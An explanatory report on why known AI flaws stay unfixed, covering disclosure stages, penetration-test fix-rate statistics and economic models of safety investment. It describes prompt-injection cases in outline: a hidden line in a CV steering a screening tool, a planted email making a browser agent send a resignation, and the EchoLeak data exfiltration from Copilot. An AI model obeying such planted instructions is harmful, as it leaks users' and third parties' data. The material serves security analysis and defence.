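# Why known AI risks go unaddressed: incentives, information and enforcement

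## What counts as a demonstrated risk, and who could act on it

Companies often keep selling an AI system after someone has shown that it has a flaw. For example, a researcher, a customer or the company's own test team finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or that an office assistant can leak files to a stranger, and months later the flaw is still there. This is partly because nobody knows how to repair some of these flaws completely. Much of the rest of the explanation concerns money and organisation: who hears about the flaw, who could repair it, who would pay for the repair, and who suffers if nobody makes it.

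A *demonstrated risk* is a flaw or harmful behaviour of an AI system that a test, study or incident has shown to occur. Prediction alone is not enough, however good the argument. The *mitigation gap* consists of the demonstrated risks that no one has fixed or reduced.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting form, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It reserves "incident" for a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, so a flaw can exist for years without an incident. An older definition, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), covered "unexpected" behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Read literally, that definition no longer covers a behaviour once everybody expects it, as people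 come to expect a long-open flaw. The 2026 wording avoids this problem. Because it includes implicit policies, it also lets an outsider object that an assistant should not send a customer list to a stranger, even where no document forbids it.

### Attacks and tests

Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI system treats text it reads, such as an email or a web page, as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in their CV telling the tool to approve it for interview, and the tool does so.

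A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker here, not the victim as in the recruiter's case. Jailbreaks are plentiful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes one crowd-sourcing effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks, each of which got a leading model to break its own company's rules.

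Red teaming means having people or other models test a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, and *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one result. The attacker planted an email in a test inbox, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. A penetration test is an attack that a company commissions on its own system to find security flaws, and it covers the permissions, settings and network around the model. A red team given only the bare model, by contrast, cannot see which files a customer will later connect to it. Both kinds of test can reveal flaws, but neither can prove that a system has none. Bengio and colleagues note that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when their access or resources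 are limited.

### The email assistant

Suppose that a *developer*, a company that trains AI models, supplies a language model to a *vendor*, a company that sells AI products. The vendor uses the model to build an office assistant, and a kitchen equipment wholesaler, the *buyer*, gives the assistant to its staff. The assistant reads incoming email, searches the company's shared files, and drafts and sends replies. Tests have shown that it sometimes obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages, so a stranger may be able to email the wholesaler and make the assistant find a document and send it out. One of the wholesaler's customers, a restaurant owner, has emailed it her bank details and some angry letters about a late delivery. She is a *third party*, someone the assistant could harm even though she neither made nor bought it.

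The product is invented, but real products have had similar flaws. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot find and expose internal data, even if the recipient clicked nothing. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported the flaw, named EchoLeak, that June, along with Microsoft's statement that no customers had been harmed. In a test described in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), another firm, Zenity Labs, built a replica of a customer-service agent and got it to email customer data to an attacker. By October 2026 the security company Barracuda was finding real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside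 Phishing Emails*.

### Fixable, reducible and disputed flaws

People who complain that a company "knew and did nothing" may be describing one of three situations. In the first, the company could have removed the flaw but did not. In the second, nobody could have removed it, but the company could have made it rarer or less harmful. In the third, the company and its critics disagreed about whether the flaw mattered.

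SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s, is the classic fixable flaw. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can type commands of their own. Programmers can prevent this completely by writing queries so that the database never runs the visitor's text as an instruction. Yet according to David C, attacks peaked only around 2010, when few of the many sites that relied on such databases had dealt with the problem, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

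Prompt injection looks similar but is worse in one respect. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so there is no boundary between them to enforce inside the model. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the flaw, and OpenAI calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The flaw is reducible, though particular routes through it can still be fixable. Microsoft closed the EchoLeak route, for example, but the underlying susceptibility remains.

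How far have companies reduced it? The figures run from under 1% to over 90%, because the tests measure different things.

| Test | What the attackers faced | Share of injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) | 13 models in a public contest; the agent had to do the harmful act and also conceal it | 0.5% to 8.5%, by model |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) | Agents whose tasks included privileged correspondence and legal filings | 9.5% to 66.2%, by model and software |
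| *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) | Coding agents in control of robot arms | 81.8% to 90.9%, by model and setting |

Comparisons within one test are more useful than reading down the table, which doesn't show that models are getting worse. In the *DTap* tests, which ran two models on the same agent software, OpenClaw, injections succeeded 65.0% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 12.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. If a vendor could have achieved something close to the lower rate but shipped a model with the higher one, it has left a mitigation gap, even though no complete fix exists. The fair standard for a reducible flaw is therefore the best protection available at the time.

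A low success rate protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each message had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 would more likely than not get one through. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards, put the success rate at about half when attackers had ten tries, based on developers' own figures. This is why David C puts more weight on limiting what a deceived system can do. A model handling a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. Under that rule, the wholesaler's assistant could not open shared files while answering outside mail, which is much of the reason the wholesaler bought it.

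The parties to a disputed flaw agree on what the system does but disagree on how bad that is. Even EchoLeak has two official scores on the standard ten-point severity scale: 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft, the vendor, and 7.5 ("high") in the US national vulnerability database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Sometimes the parties disagree on whether the flaw is a security issue at all. When the security company Tenable reported a prompt injection in GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, the vendor replied that another feature should prevent it and that it was "not a security issue", according to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*.

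Even honest assessors can underestimate or overestimate severity. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* describes three Copilot flaws, none very worrying alone, that together let an attacker steal data. Microsoft rated the combination critical, but someone judging each report separately could reasonably have given all three low priority. Severity can also be overstated because people who find flaws benefit from raising alarm. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros calls the Zenity report sobering but admits to being instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports after seeing too many overhyped ones.

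So an open flaw is not by itself evidence of neglect. But any vendor can make the same excuses, including one that could easily fix the flaw. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote in August 2025 that most people building these systems seemed to be "just pretending" that prompt injection did not exist. That claim is too broad to cover OpenAI, which discussed the problem publicly that December. Still, when a flaw is called "unsolvable", it is easy to overlook the possibility that some developers are ignoring it.

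### From finding to fix

A finding must pass through six stages before it reduces a risk: someone discovers the flaw, someone reports it, the vendor agrees that it is a flaw, someone fixes it, buyers adopt the fix, and someone checks that the fix works. The sequence is adapted from *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws. A different party can stop the process at almost every stage.

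Anyone can discover a flaw, but insiders can see more of the system. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker can read the target model's reasoning, which the company does not show to outside users. When insiders find a flaw, their company decides whether to tell anyone else.

An outsider who finds a flaw in an AI product can have difficulty deciding whom to tell. A report about the email assistant could go to the vendor, to the developer of the model inside it, or to both. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that failures can carry over between models and systems, so other products may have the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers did not know which reporting channels existed and that recipients rarely passed reports on. Tenable first wrote to GitHub about the Copilot Chat flaw on 9 July 2025 but could not use the portal that GitHub required. It got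 the report into a working channel at Microsoft on 6 August.

The vendor decides whether to accept a report of a flaw. Most vendors that take reports publish a disclosure policy, which sets out which flaws outsiders may report, how, and whether the vendor pays for them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the policies of 264 AI vendors. Only a minority mention AI flaws. Where policies do address them, prompt injection is in scope 71% of the time and jailbreaking 27%, so a vendor may accept a report of one behaviour and reject a report of another that is equally well demonstrated. A finder whose report is rejected can still publish it. Researchers commonly give a vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, before they release details, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that a finder can get an entry in the public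 catalogue of vulnerabilities from an independent issuer, without the vendor's cooperation.

The fix falls to whoever controls the faulty part. For the email assistant, only the developer can retrain the model to resist planted instructions, and only the vendor can restrict what the assistant may open or send. Even a company that is willing to fix a flaw may be slow. Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak. Aim's co-founder told Goldman this was partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to find the right teams and explain it to them. Microsoft learned of another set of Copilot flaws in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, and patched them in August 2026, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

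Fixes sometimes reach buyers automatically. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install when Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. Buyers who run the software themselves have to apply the fix and put up with the disruption. If a flaw can only be reduced, buyers have work to do wherever the software runs. For example, OpenAI advises people who use its browser agent to limit the accounts it can reach, read its requests for confirmation carefully, and give it narrow instructions. A buyer who ignores all of this advice keeps much of the risk that the vendor believes it has reduced.

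CERT/CC makes the person who reported a flaw responsible for checking the fix. This step is easy to skip, but a first fix may not be enough. Microsoft tried one for EchoLeak in April 2025 and discovered further problems in May. A successful check proves less for prompt injection than for ordinary software flaws, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways and a retest may show only that the old wording no longer works.

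CERT/CC's table of roles does not include regulators. They are involved mainly through laws such as the EU's AI Act, which is beginning to require companies to report serious incidents, but these reports come only after harm has occurred. Before a release, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for anyone else to validate that decision.

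### What each party knows and stands to lose

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. If the assistant leaks the restaurant owner's bank details, she bears a loss that neither the vendor nor the wholesaler counted when they agreed on a price.

An information asymmetry exists when the seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer can find out. The vendor has the assistant's test results, while the wholesaler has seen only a sales demonstration.

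The developer knows from its own tests how often its model obeys planted instructions, and whether the latest version does better than the previous one. It does not know that a wholesaler has connected the model to a folder of customer accounts. It risks losing its reputation and, if vendors start to care, their business.

The vendor knows what the assistant can open and send, and it has read whatever outsiders have reported. It could lose customers or face claims from them. The size of those claims is hard to predict because responsibility is spread over several companies, and Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can handle such cases.

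The wholesaler knows what is in its files and how many strangers write to it, and it may have read that assistants of this kind are vulnerable to prompt injection. To judge the danger, it would also need to know how often such attacks succeed against its own assistant, but it cannot tell. It could lose confidential documents and its customers' goodwill, and it may never learn how. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot concealed where the instructions had come from, so the user could not trace what had happened.

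The restaurant owner knows none of this. She could lose money and privacy, and she has no contract with the vendor or the developer. Her only precaution is to stop emailing sensitive information, but she has no reason to do that unless the wholesaler tells her that an assistant reads her messages.

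## How many known flaws stay unfixed

The best repeated count of which AI flaws get fixed comes from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. Cobalt's testers log each flaw they find in a customer's software, and the same system tracks repairs. Cobalt removes anything that identifies a customer and sends the records to a research firm, the Cyentia Institute, for analysis, according to Cobalt's press release *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*. The latest report, Cyentia's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), draws on more than 16,500 tests of all kinds of software at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years.

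Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of test. The share fixed was 21% a year earlier, according to the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025).

So of every 100 flaws testers find in AI applications, 32 are high risk. Customers fix about 12 of those and leave about 20 open. The table shows the same calculation for the 2025 edition, which also gives a fix rate for serious findings across all tests (69%).

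| For every 100 findings | High risk | Fixed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tests, 2026 edition | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| AI tests, 2025 edition | 32 | 7 | 25 |
| All tests, 2025 edition | 13 | 9 | 4 |

AI applications do badly twice over. Testers find more serious flaws in them, and customers fix a smaller share.

Most of the customers appear to be vendors that add AI features to their own software, often using a model that another company trained. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often developers fix flaws in the models themselves.

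### The typical organisation and the typical flaw

The 2026 edition also reports that the "typical organization" resolves 86% of its high-risk findings. This figure differs from the 38% probably because the two were calculated differently.

The 38% is the share of high-risk AI findings that customers fixed, with all customers' findings pooled. The 86% seems to be based on rates for individual organisations. The Cyentia Institute's *High Performance in a High-Risk Environment?* calculates a separate resolution rate for each organisation, for the first time in the series, and the "typical" organisation is presumably the median one.

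These methods can give very different answers from the same data. Suppose two companies each have 10 serious flaws and fix 9, while a third has 80 and fixes 20. The typical company has fixed 90% of its flaws, but the three together have fixed only 38 out of 100.

Cobalt's *Key takeaways from the State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) reports that 57% of organisations had fixed at least 90% of their serious findings, so the median organisation had too. But only 69% of all serious findings had been fixed, partly because 15% of organisations had fixed 10% or less of theirs.

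Comparing AI with another type of test is safer. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) gives a resolution rate of 38.4% for AI and 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, so AI flaws get fixed about half as often.

### How long flaws stay open

In the 2025 data, AI tests had the lowest fix rate of any type of test but the shortest average time to fix, at 19 days. The average looked good because it excluded unfixed flaws.

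A "half-life" avoids this by counting findings that are still open. It is the number of days until an organisation has fixed half of all its findings. If a company fixes four of ten flaws within a week and ignores the other six, its average fix time is under a week, but it has not reached its half-life. Cyentia estimates half-lives with survival analysis, a statistical method that counts a flaw still open after 100 days as having lasted at least that long. In Cobalt's *State of Pentesting in the Healthcare Industry* (2026), high-risk flaws have an average fix time of 37 days and a half-life of 55, which suggests that healthcare companies fix the easier ones quickly and let others wait.

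The fastest tenth of organisations fix half of their high-risk findings within 10 days, while the slowest tenth take 249 days. Those figures cover all software. Customers have fixed fewer than half of AI findings overall.

Fast organisations don't seem to be fast simply because they have fewer serious problems. Cyentia found both fast and slow organisations, whether few or many of their findings were serious. In one of the fastest, more than 60% of findings were high risk. Cobalt, which sells continuous testing, credits it for the faster fixes. Continuous testing may help, but a company organised enough to do it might have fixed its flaws quickly anyway.

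### How far the 38% could be off

The first uncertainty is the size of the AI sample. A notice for a Cobalt webinar, *Inside the 2.7x Problem*, mentions "thousands" of AI tests, but the percentages in *The AI Pentesting Pulse* suggest a smaller number of findings. *The AI Pentesting Pulse* lists several types of AI flaw, with each type's share of all findings and the share of that type rated high severity. All of these percentages fit a total of about 400 findings. For example, "excessive agency", meaning that an AI system can do more than it should, accounts for 4% of findings, which would be 16 out of 400. If 6 of those 16 were high risk, the share would be exactly the 37.5% that Cobalt reports. A larger total could produce the same percentages, so this is only an inference. If it is right, and the resolution rate comes from a sample of similar size, the 38% is based on roughly 130 high-risk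 findings, and chance alone could move it by about eight points in either direction.

Cobalt also has a reason to make AI flaws look numerous and neglected. Its sales page, *Software Services*, calls the 38% "industry-wide", although the figure describes only Cobalt's own customers. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) rounds the 62% left unfixed up to "2 out of 3". These exaggerations don't affect the underlying count. Inflated severity ratings would be a bigger problem, because Cyentia works from Cobalt's records and has no obvious way to check a tester's judgement. If testers had overrated 8 of the 32 high-risk flaws, and customers had sensibly left those 8 alone, customers would have fixed 12 of the 24 correctly rated flaws, or half rather than 38%.

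The customers are not a random sample. A company that pays for a penetration test probably cares more about security than one that doesn't, so the fix rate among all companies with known AI flaws could be lower. It could also be higher, because companies may commission tests mainly for their most complicated products, which are harder to fix. In the 2025 data, small companies fixed 81% of their serious findings and large ones 60%, so a change in the mix of small and large customers could move the overall rate by as much as 21 points. The effect on AI findings alone could be larger or smaller.

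Some open flaws are new. If testers reported a flaw a week before the data ended, the customer had little time to fix it. As AI testing grows, recent findings make up more of the total, which lowers the fix rate. But high-risk AI flaws take an average of 36 days to repair, so newness is a poor explanation for findings that are still open after a year.

A customer may also contain a flaw without recording it as fixed. For example, the vendor of the wholesaler's email assistant might stop it from sending attachments to strangers but leave the finding open because the model still obeys planted instructions. If customers had contained a quarter of the 20 open flaws in this way, they would have fixed or contained about 54% of all the high-risk flaws. To match the rate for APIs, they would need to have contained more than three-fifths of the open flaws, even if no open API flaws had been contained.

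A flaw can also be recorded as fixed when it remains. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) describes an AI tutor that testers manipulated into discussing topics unsuitable for its students. The testers recommended stricter filters and better instructions for the model. A company could add both, pass a retest and close the finding, but a student might still get the tutor to discuss those topics by wording the request differently.

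### Flaws with no complete fix

Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes the low rate largely to flaws inside the models, which customers often cannot fix themselves. Prompt injection is the obvious candidate for such a flaw. It accounts for 37.6% of AI findings in the 2026 data, and testers rated about a third of those high risk. Of every 100 AI findings, then, 32 are high risk, and about 13 of those are prompt injection.

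If customers fixed none of those 13, all 12 repairs would be among the other 19 flaws, a rate of 63%. That is well above 38% but still below the 77% for APIs.

It goes too far to close the rest of the gap by assuming that customers also never fix excessive agency or the disclosure of sensitive information, because companies can do something about all three. In one case Cobalt describes, testers used prompt injection to make a financial company's fraud-detection system reveal personal data. The fix was to limit what the model could read and include in its answers.

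Ollmann's explanation also fits the 2024 data less well. The most common finding in AI tests that year was SQL injection, which is entirely preventable, at 19.4%. Prompt injection made up only 11.5%. Even if all of those prompt injections had been high risk and impossible to fix, customers would have fixed only about a third of the other high-risk flaws. This estimate is rough because the breakdown by type covers 2024, while the fix rate covers tests from 2022 to 2025. Still, technical impossibility cannot be the main reason so many flaws stayed open.

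The same Cobalt report suggests more ordinary reasons, including a shortage of expertise and security teams that join a project too late. Some companies also knowingly accept the risk, perhaps because a repair would cost more than they expect to lose. A low resolution rate does not show whether a company made that calculation or never looked at the finding.

### The rise from 21% to 38%

The improvement is probably real, since a rise of 17 points would be unlikely to arise by chance, even with only a few hundred findings. But the two editions do not track a fixed set of flaws from one year to the next, so it is harder to tell what improved.

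The 21% fix rate comes from AI tests done between 2022 and 2025, and the 2026 edition covers five years, so the samples probably overlap. The rate could have risen because customers fixed old findings or because they fixed a larger share of new ones. If half of the findings in the 2026 sample were new and customers had fixed no more of the old ones, they must have fixed about 55% of the new ones, a much larger improvement than the overall rate suggests.

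The average time to fix a high-risk AI flaw also rose, from 19 days to 36. Cobalt sees this as good news because, in its view, customers fixed only the easy flaws in 2025 and are now attempting the hard ones. That is plausible, but customers slowly clearing a backlog of easy flaws would produce the same numbers.

Another reason for caution is that prompt injection grew from about a ninth of AI findings to more than a third, which should have lowered the fix rate. Customers may have become much better at limiting the damage. They may also have become more willing to call a partial measure a fix, which is easier to do with prompt injection than with SQL injection.

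The number of open flaws can rise even when a larger share is fixed. Out of 100 high-risk findings, a fix rate of 21% leaves 79 open and a rate of 38% leaves 62. But if the number of findings grew by 30% over the same period, to 130, about 81 would be open.

### Evidence from outside Cobalt

All of these figures come from the records of one company, Cobalt. Press coverage such as SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025) repeats Cobalt's results, so it does not independently confirm them.

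After closing the EchoLeak route in Copilot, Microsoft took eight months to patch a later set of flaws, which is at the slow end of the range of delays that Cyentia found. Both repairs would count as successes in a resolution rate like Cobalt's, which would not show that the same kind of failure had come back.

Databases of AI incidents let researchers count how often a type of failure happens, but they are less useful for estimating how many known flaws stay unfixed. The count may rise just because more people use a product, and an incident report may not show whether anyone had already warned the vendor.

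A more direct test would be to try a published attack on each later version of a model. Testers would need to vary the wording of each attack. This would also cover the developers, whom Cobalt's data mostly leave out. Cobalt's resolution rates do not come from such repeated tests, so they cannot show whether newer models resist old attacks better.

Surveys have a different weakness, because companies may not know what has happened to them or may not want to admit it. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) reports that 19% of 450 security professionals surveyed said their organisation had experienced an AI security incident, while 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. The true share among these organisations could therefore be anything from 19% to 56%. Not every incident began with a neglected flaw, either. Respondents most often blamed employees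 who used AI tools without approval (44%), and 34% mentioned prompt injection. An official survey could avoid Cobalt's commercial interest, but companies could still decline to answer unless they were required to. It would also need to ask whether anyone had reported the flaw before the incident.

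## The developer's costs and benefits of fixing a flaw

A company may leave a known flaw open because it expects the repair to cost it more than the harm would. The comparison fits on one line. A profit-seeking firm fixes a flaw when

s × H > C + F

H is the expected harm that the fix prevents, and s is the share of that harm that the firm bears. C is the cost of the fix, and F is the revenue the firm loses because the fix delays the product or makes it less useful. The firm does not count harm that others bear in this calculation.

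Suppose the vendor of the email assistant has sold it to thousands of companies and could stop it from opening shared files while it handles outside mail. The change would prevent $10 million of expected harm to buyers and to third parties such as the restaurant owner. It would cost $1 million to build and another $1 million in lost sales. The vendor expects to bear a tenth of the harm, mostly by losing customers.

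| | Society | The vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | $10 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the fix (C) | −$1 million | −$1 million |
| Lost revenue (F) | −$1 million | −$1 million |
| Net result | +$8 million | −$1 million |

The fix is worth $8 million to society but loses the vendor $1 million, so the vendor leaves the flaw alone. The vendor would fix it only if its share, s, exceeded (C + F) / H, which is 0.2. Raising s from 0.1 to 0.15 would make the flaw more expensive for the vendor, but not enough for the vendor to fix it.

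The share s could be as low as a tenth if, for example, victims notice only half of the harm, they can trace 40% of what they notice to the assistant, and the vendor ends up paying for half of what they trace (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1). If victims could trace everything they noticed, s would rise to 0.25 and the vendor would make the fix, even with no change in the law. This is one reason it matters that Copilot concealed the source of the instructions in the EchoLeak attack.

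The $8 million is a rough figure because lost revenue is an imperfect measure of the loss to society. If customers leave for a rival's assistant that serves them almost as well, society loses less than the vendor does. Customers who stay but miss the file search are also worse off, and that loss to society doesn't appear in the vendor's accounts.

A firm's decisions can follow its own costs and benefits even if nobody calculates them. For example, a manager who ranks repairs by how many customers complain will put off those that mainly protect people who aren't customers.

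### Who pays when security fails

This reasoning comes from the economics of information security. In the retrospective *Security Economics*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson recalls that the field is often dated to *Why Information Security is Hard*, a paper he gave in December 2001. The paper compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed.

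American banks suffered much less fraud than the European banks, as expected under the rule. But they also spent less on security, which the rule would not predict. Anderson's explanation is that they spent the money more effectively. So a firm's share of the harm may affect how carefully it chooses its defences as well as how much it spends on them. A vendor with a low share could have a large safety budget and still neglect the most important flaw. A comparison of a few countries can't settle this, since their banks also differed in other ways.

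Anderson also repeats an example from the economist Hal Varian. A computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects the computer from attack, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using the computer to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) argued that incentives were becoming as important as technical questions, because distributed systems connect machines whose owners have different interests. The email assistant is such a system, since it depends on a developer, a vendor and a wholesaler.

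### How much a firm should spend

The rule treats a fix as a yes-or-no decision, but a firm can usually also choose how much to spend. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out the best amount for a firm protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. Let L be the firm's potential loss, meaning the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage a successful one would do. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds against the present defences, and p(z) the lower probability once the firm has spent a further z dollars. The expected net benefit of the spending is

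[v − p(z)] × L − z

The firm should stop when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

The answer depends on how quickly spending lowers the probability of a breach. Gordon and Loeb tried two formulas:

p(z) = v / (αz + 1)^β  and  p(z) = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how productive the spending is. Under both formulas, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of vL, and often much less, where vL is the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing more.

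In one of their numerical cases, a flaw could cause a loss of $400,000, attacks always succeed unless the firm spends more, and the first formula applies with α = 0.00001 and β = 1. The firm should then spend $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss, even though attacks would still succeed half the time. So even a firm that bears all of the harm does not aim for perfect security.

The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model counts only its own losses. The table shows how the same case changes if part of the $400,000 falls on other people.

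| Share of the loss the firm bears | Best spending for the firm | Attacks that still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All | $100,000 | 50% |
| Half | $41,421 | 71% |
| A quarter or less | Nothing | 100% |

A firm stops spending on fixing a flaw well before its share of the resulting loss falls to zero. A firm that bears a tenth of the loss spends nothing, just like a firm that bears none.

The 37% limit, now a rule of thumb, holds only under certain conditions. Each extra dollar must reduce the risk by less than the one before. The firm must already have some security in place, so that new measures bring no fixed starting cost. The loss must not be catastrophic, because Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes and would not pay extra to avoid a small chance of ruin. Their proof covers only certain formulas for p(z). Mathematicians have since extended the result to many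 others, though not all, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model.

Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found exceptions. Willemson started from threats that a firm can remove completely if it spends enough, then adjusted the example to satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions. The best amount to spend could come close to 50% of the expected loss, or to 100% if Willemson also dropped a technical requirement about the smoothness of the curve. Willemson also points out that there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's formulas describes any real defence.

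Gordon and Loeb's model also assumes a fixed threat, but in prompt injection, a person who writes malicious emails can reword them in response to a new defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also makes choices, and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model suggests.

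A vendor that cited the 37% limit to defend a small safety budget would also need to specify which losses it was counting. If the expected loss were the full $10 million of harm from the email assistant, the limit would be about $3.7 million. If it were only the tenth that the vendor bears, the limit would be about $370,000, too little to pay for the $1 million fix. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon and colleagues later extended the model to include costs to outsiders, and in that version the socially best spending depends on the combined losses of the firm and outsiders.

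### When developers and vendors share the work

The discussion so far has assumed that one firm makes all the decisions. In practice, the developer can train the model to be safer, each vendor can train it further for its own product, and both would prefer the other to pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a theoretical paper, models one developer that supplies several competing vendors. In its example, the vendors are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

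The game has four stages:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in the safety of its model.
2. The developer bargains with each vendor separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each vendor decides how much safety training to add.
4. The vendors compete by choosing how much to sell, and prices adjust until buyers take all of it.

Each company looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the stages in reverse order. What links them is a vendor's cost per unit sold:

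cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The amount of safety training data is n for the developer and k for the vendor. The developer's data are less relevant to any one product, so Tsoy raises n to a power ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples count as much as 100 of the vendor's. The constant a is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents that training can reduce, and β sets how quickly that extra cost falls as training increases. If β is 1, doubling the effective amount of training halves the extra cost. Tsoy derives this formula from research on how models improve with more data, but it is mathematically the same as Gordon and Loeb's first formula.

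In the third stage, each vendor has a target for total safety training and makes up whatever the developer has not supplied. If the target is 1,000 examples and the developer's work is worth 400, the vendor adds 600. If the developer's contribution rises to 700, the vendor adds only 300, which saves the vendor money but makes the product no safer. Only a contribution above 1,000 would make the product safer.

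The developer benefits from this saving because it can charge more for a model that costs vendors less to make safe. Tsoy assumes that accidents don't cost the developer anything directly, so higher fees are its only reward. But it has already spent the money on data by the time bargaining begins, and it gets only part of the vendors' gain. If it gets half under a subscription fee, ρ is 0.5, and the vendors are still adding training of their own, the developer collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the companies' combined profit. The vendors would be better off if they jointly paid it to collect more, but each bargains alone.

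This underinvestment is possible but not certain. One improvement to the model benefits every vendor, so the developer's return grows with the number of vendors. With enough vendors, the developer may improve the model so much that the vendors add nothing.

Competition, by contrast, pushes vendors to invest more. A vendor that reduces its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Those customers add to the vendor's sales but not to the industry's, so vendors invest more than would maximize their combined profit. With five vendors, moderately similar products and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas give a target about 50% above the one that would maximize the industry's profit.

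Competing vendors could invest more in safety than their shareholders would collectively like and still leave most of the harm to third parties untouched, so such overinvestment doesn't imply that AI products are too safe. Tsoy's formula includes only the accident costs that reach the vendor, such as fines and damage to its reputation. If the restaurant owner loses money and never finds out why, her loss adds nothing to b. The model therefore takes s as given and describes how the companies divide up the work that remains worth doing. Harm left untouched in this way would fit the low fix rate for AI flaws among Cobalt's customers.

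In an appendix, Tsoy finds that including the harm to consumers does not always raise the best level of safety investment. Safer products are cheaper to sell, so people use them more. If an assistant made 10% fewer errors per message but handled 20% more messages, it would make 8% more errors in total. Moving existing liability from vendors to the developer would not help either, because in the model the developer recovers the money through its fees.

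Tsoy offers no data on real companies, and the model covers lower-impact errors that become rarer with training, not catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that companies can add safety training without making their AI systems less useful, so the model has no equivalent of F. This assumption may be close enough to the truth for toxic language or bad legal advice, but it fits prompt injection less well.

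### The function a fix takes away

Before AI, software developers also risked making their products less useful by fixing flaws. Microsoft's Windows NT, an operating system from the 1990s, had controls on which files and functions a program could use, but most applications ran with an administrator's full powers and bypassed these controls. Anderson argued that making the controls mandatory would have reduced the value of Windows NT by making applications harder to write. Microsoft needed programmers because their applications attracted users.

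Attackers want the same access that makes an AI agent useful. For example, blocking an assistant from opening files prevents it from leaking them, but also from finding last month's invoice. The blog post *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* calls the flaw a design choice, a trade-off between power and risk, and says "Anything your agent can do for you, an attacker can do too". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that experts described the risk as "a feature not a bug".

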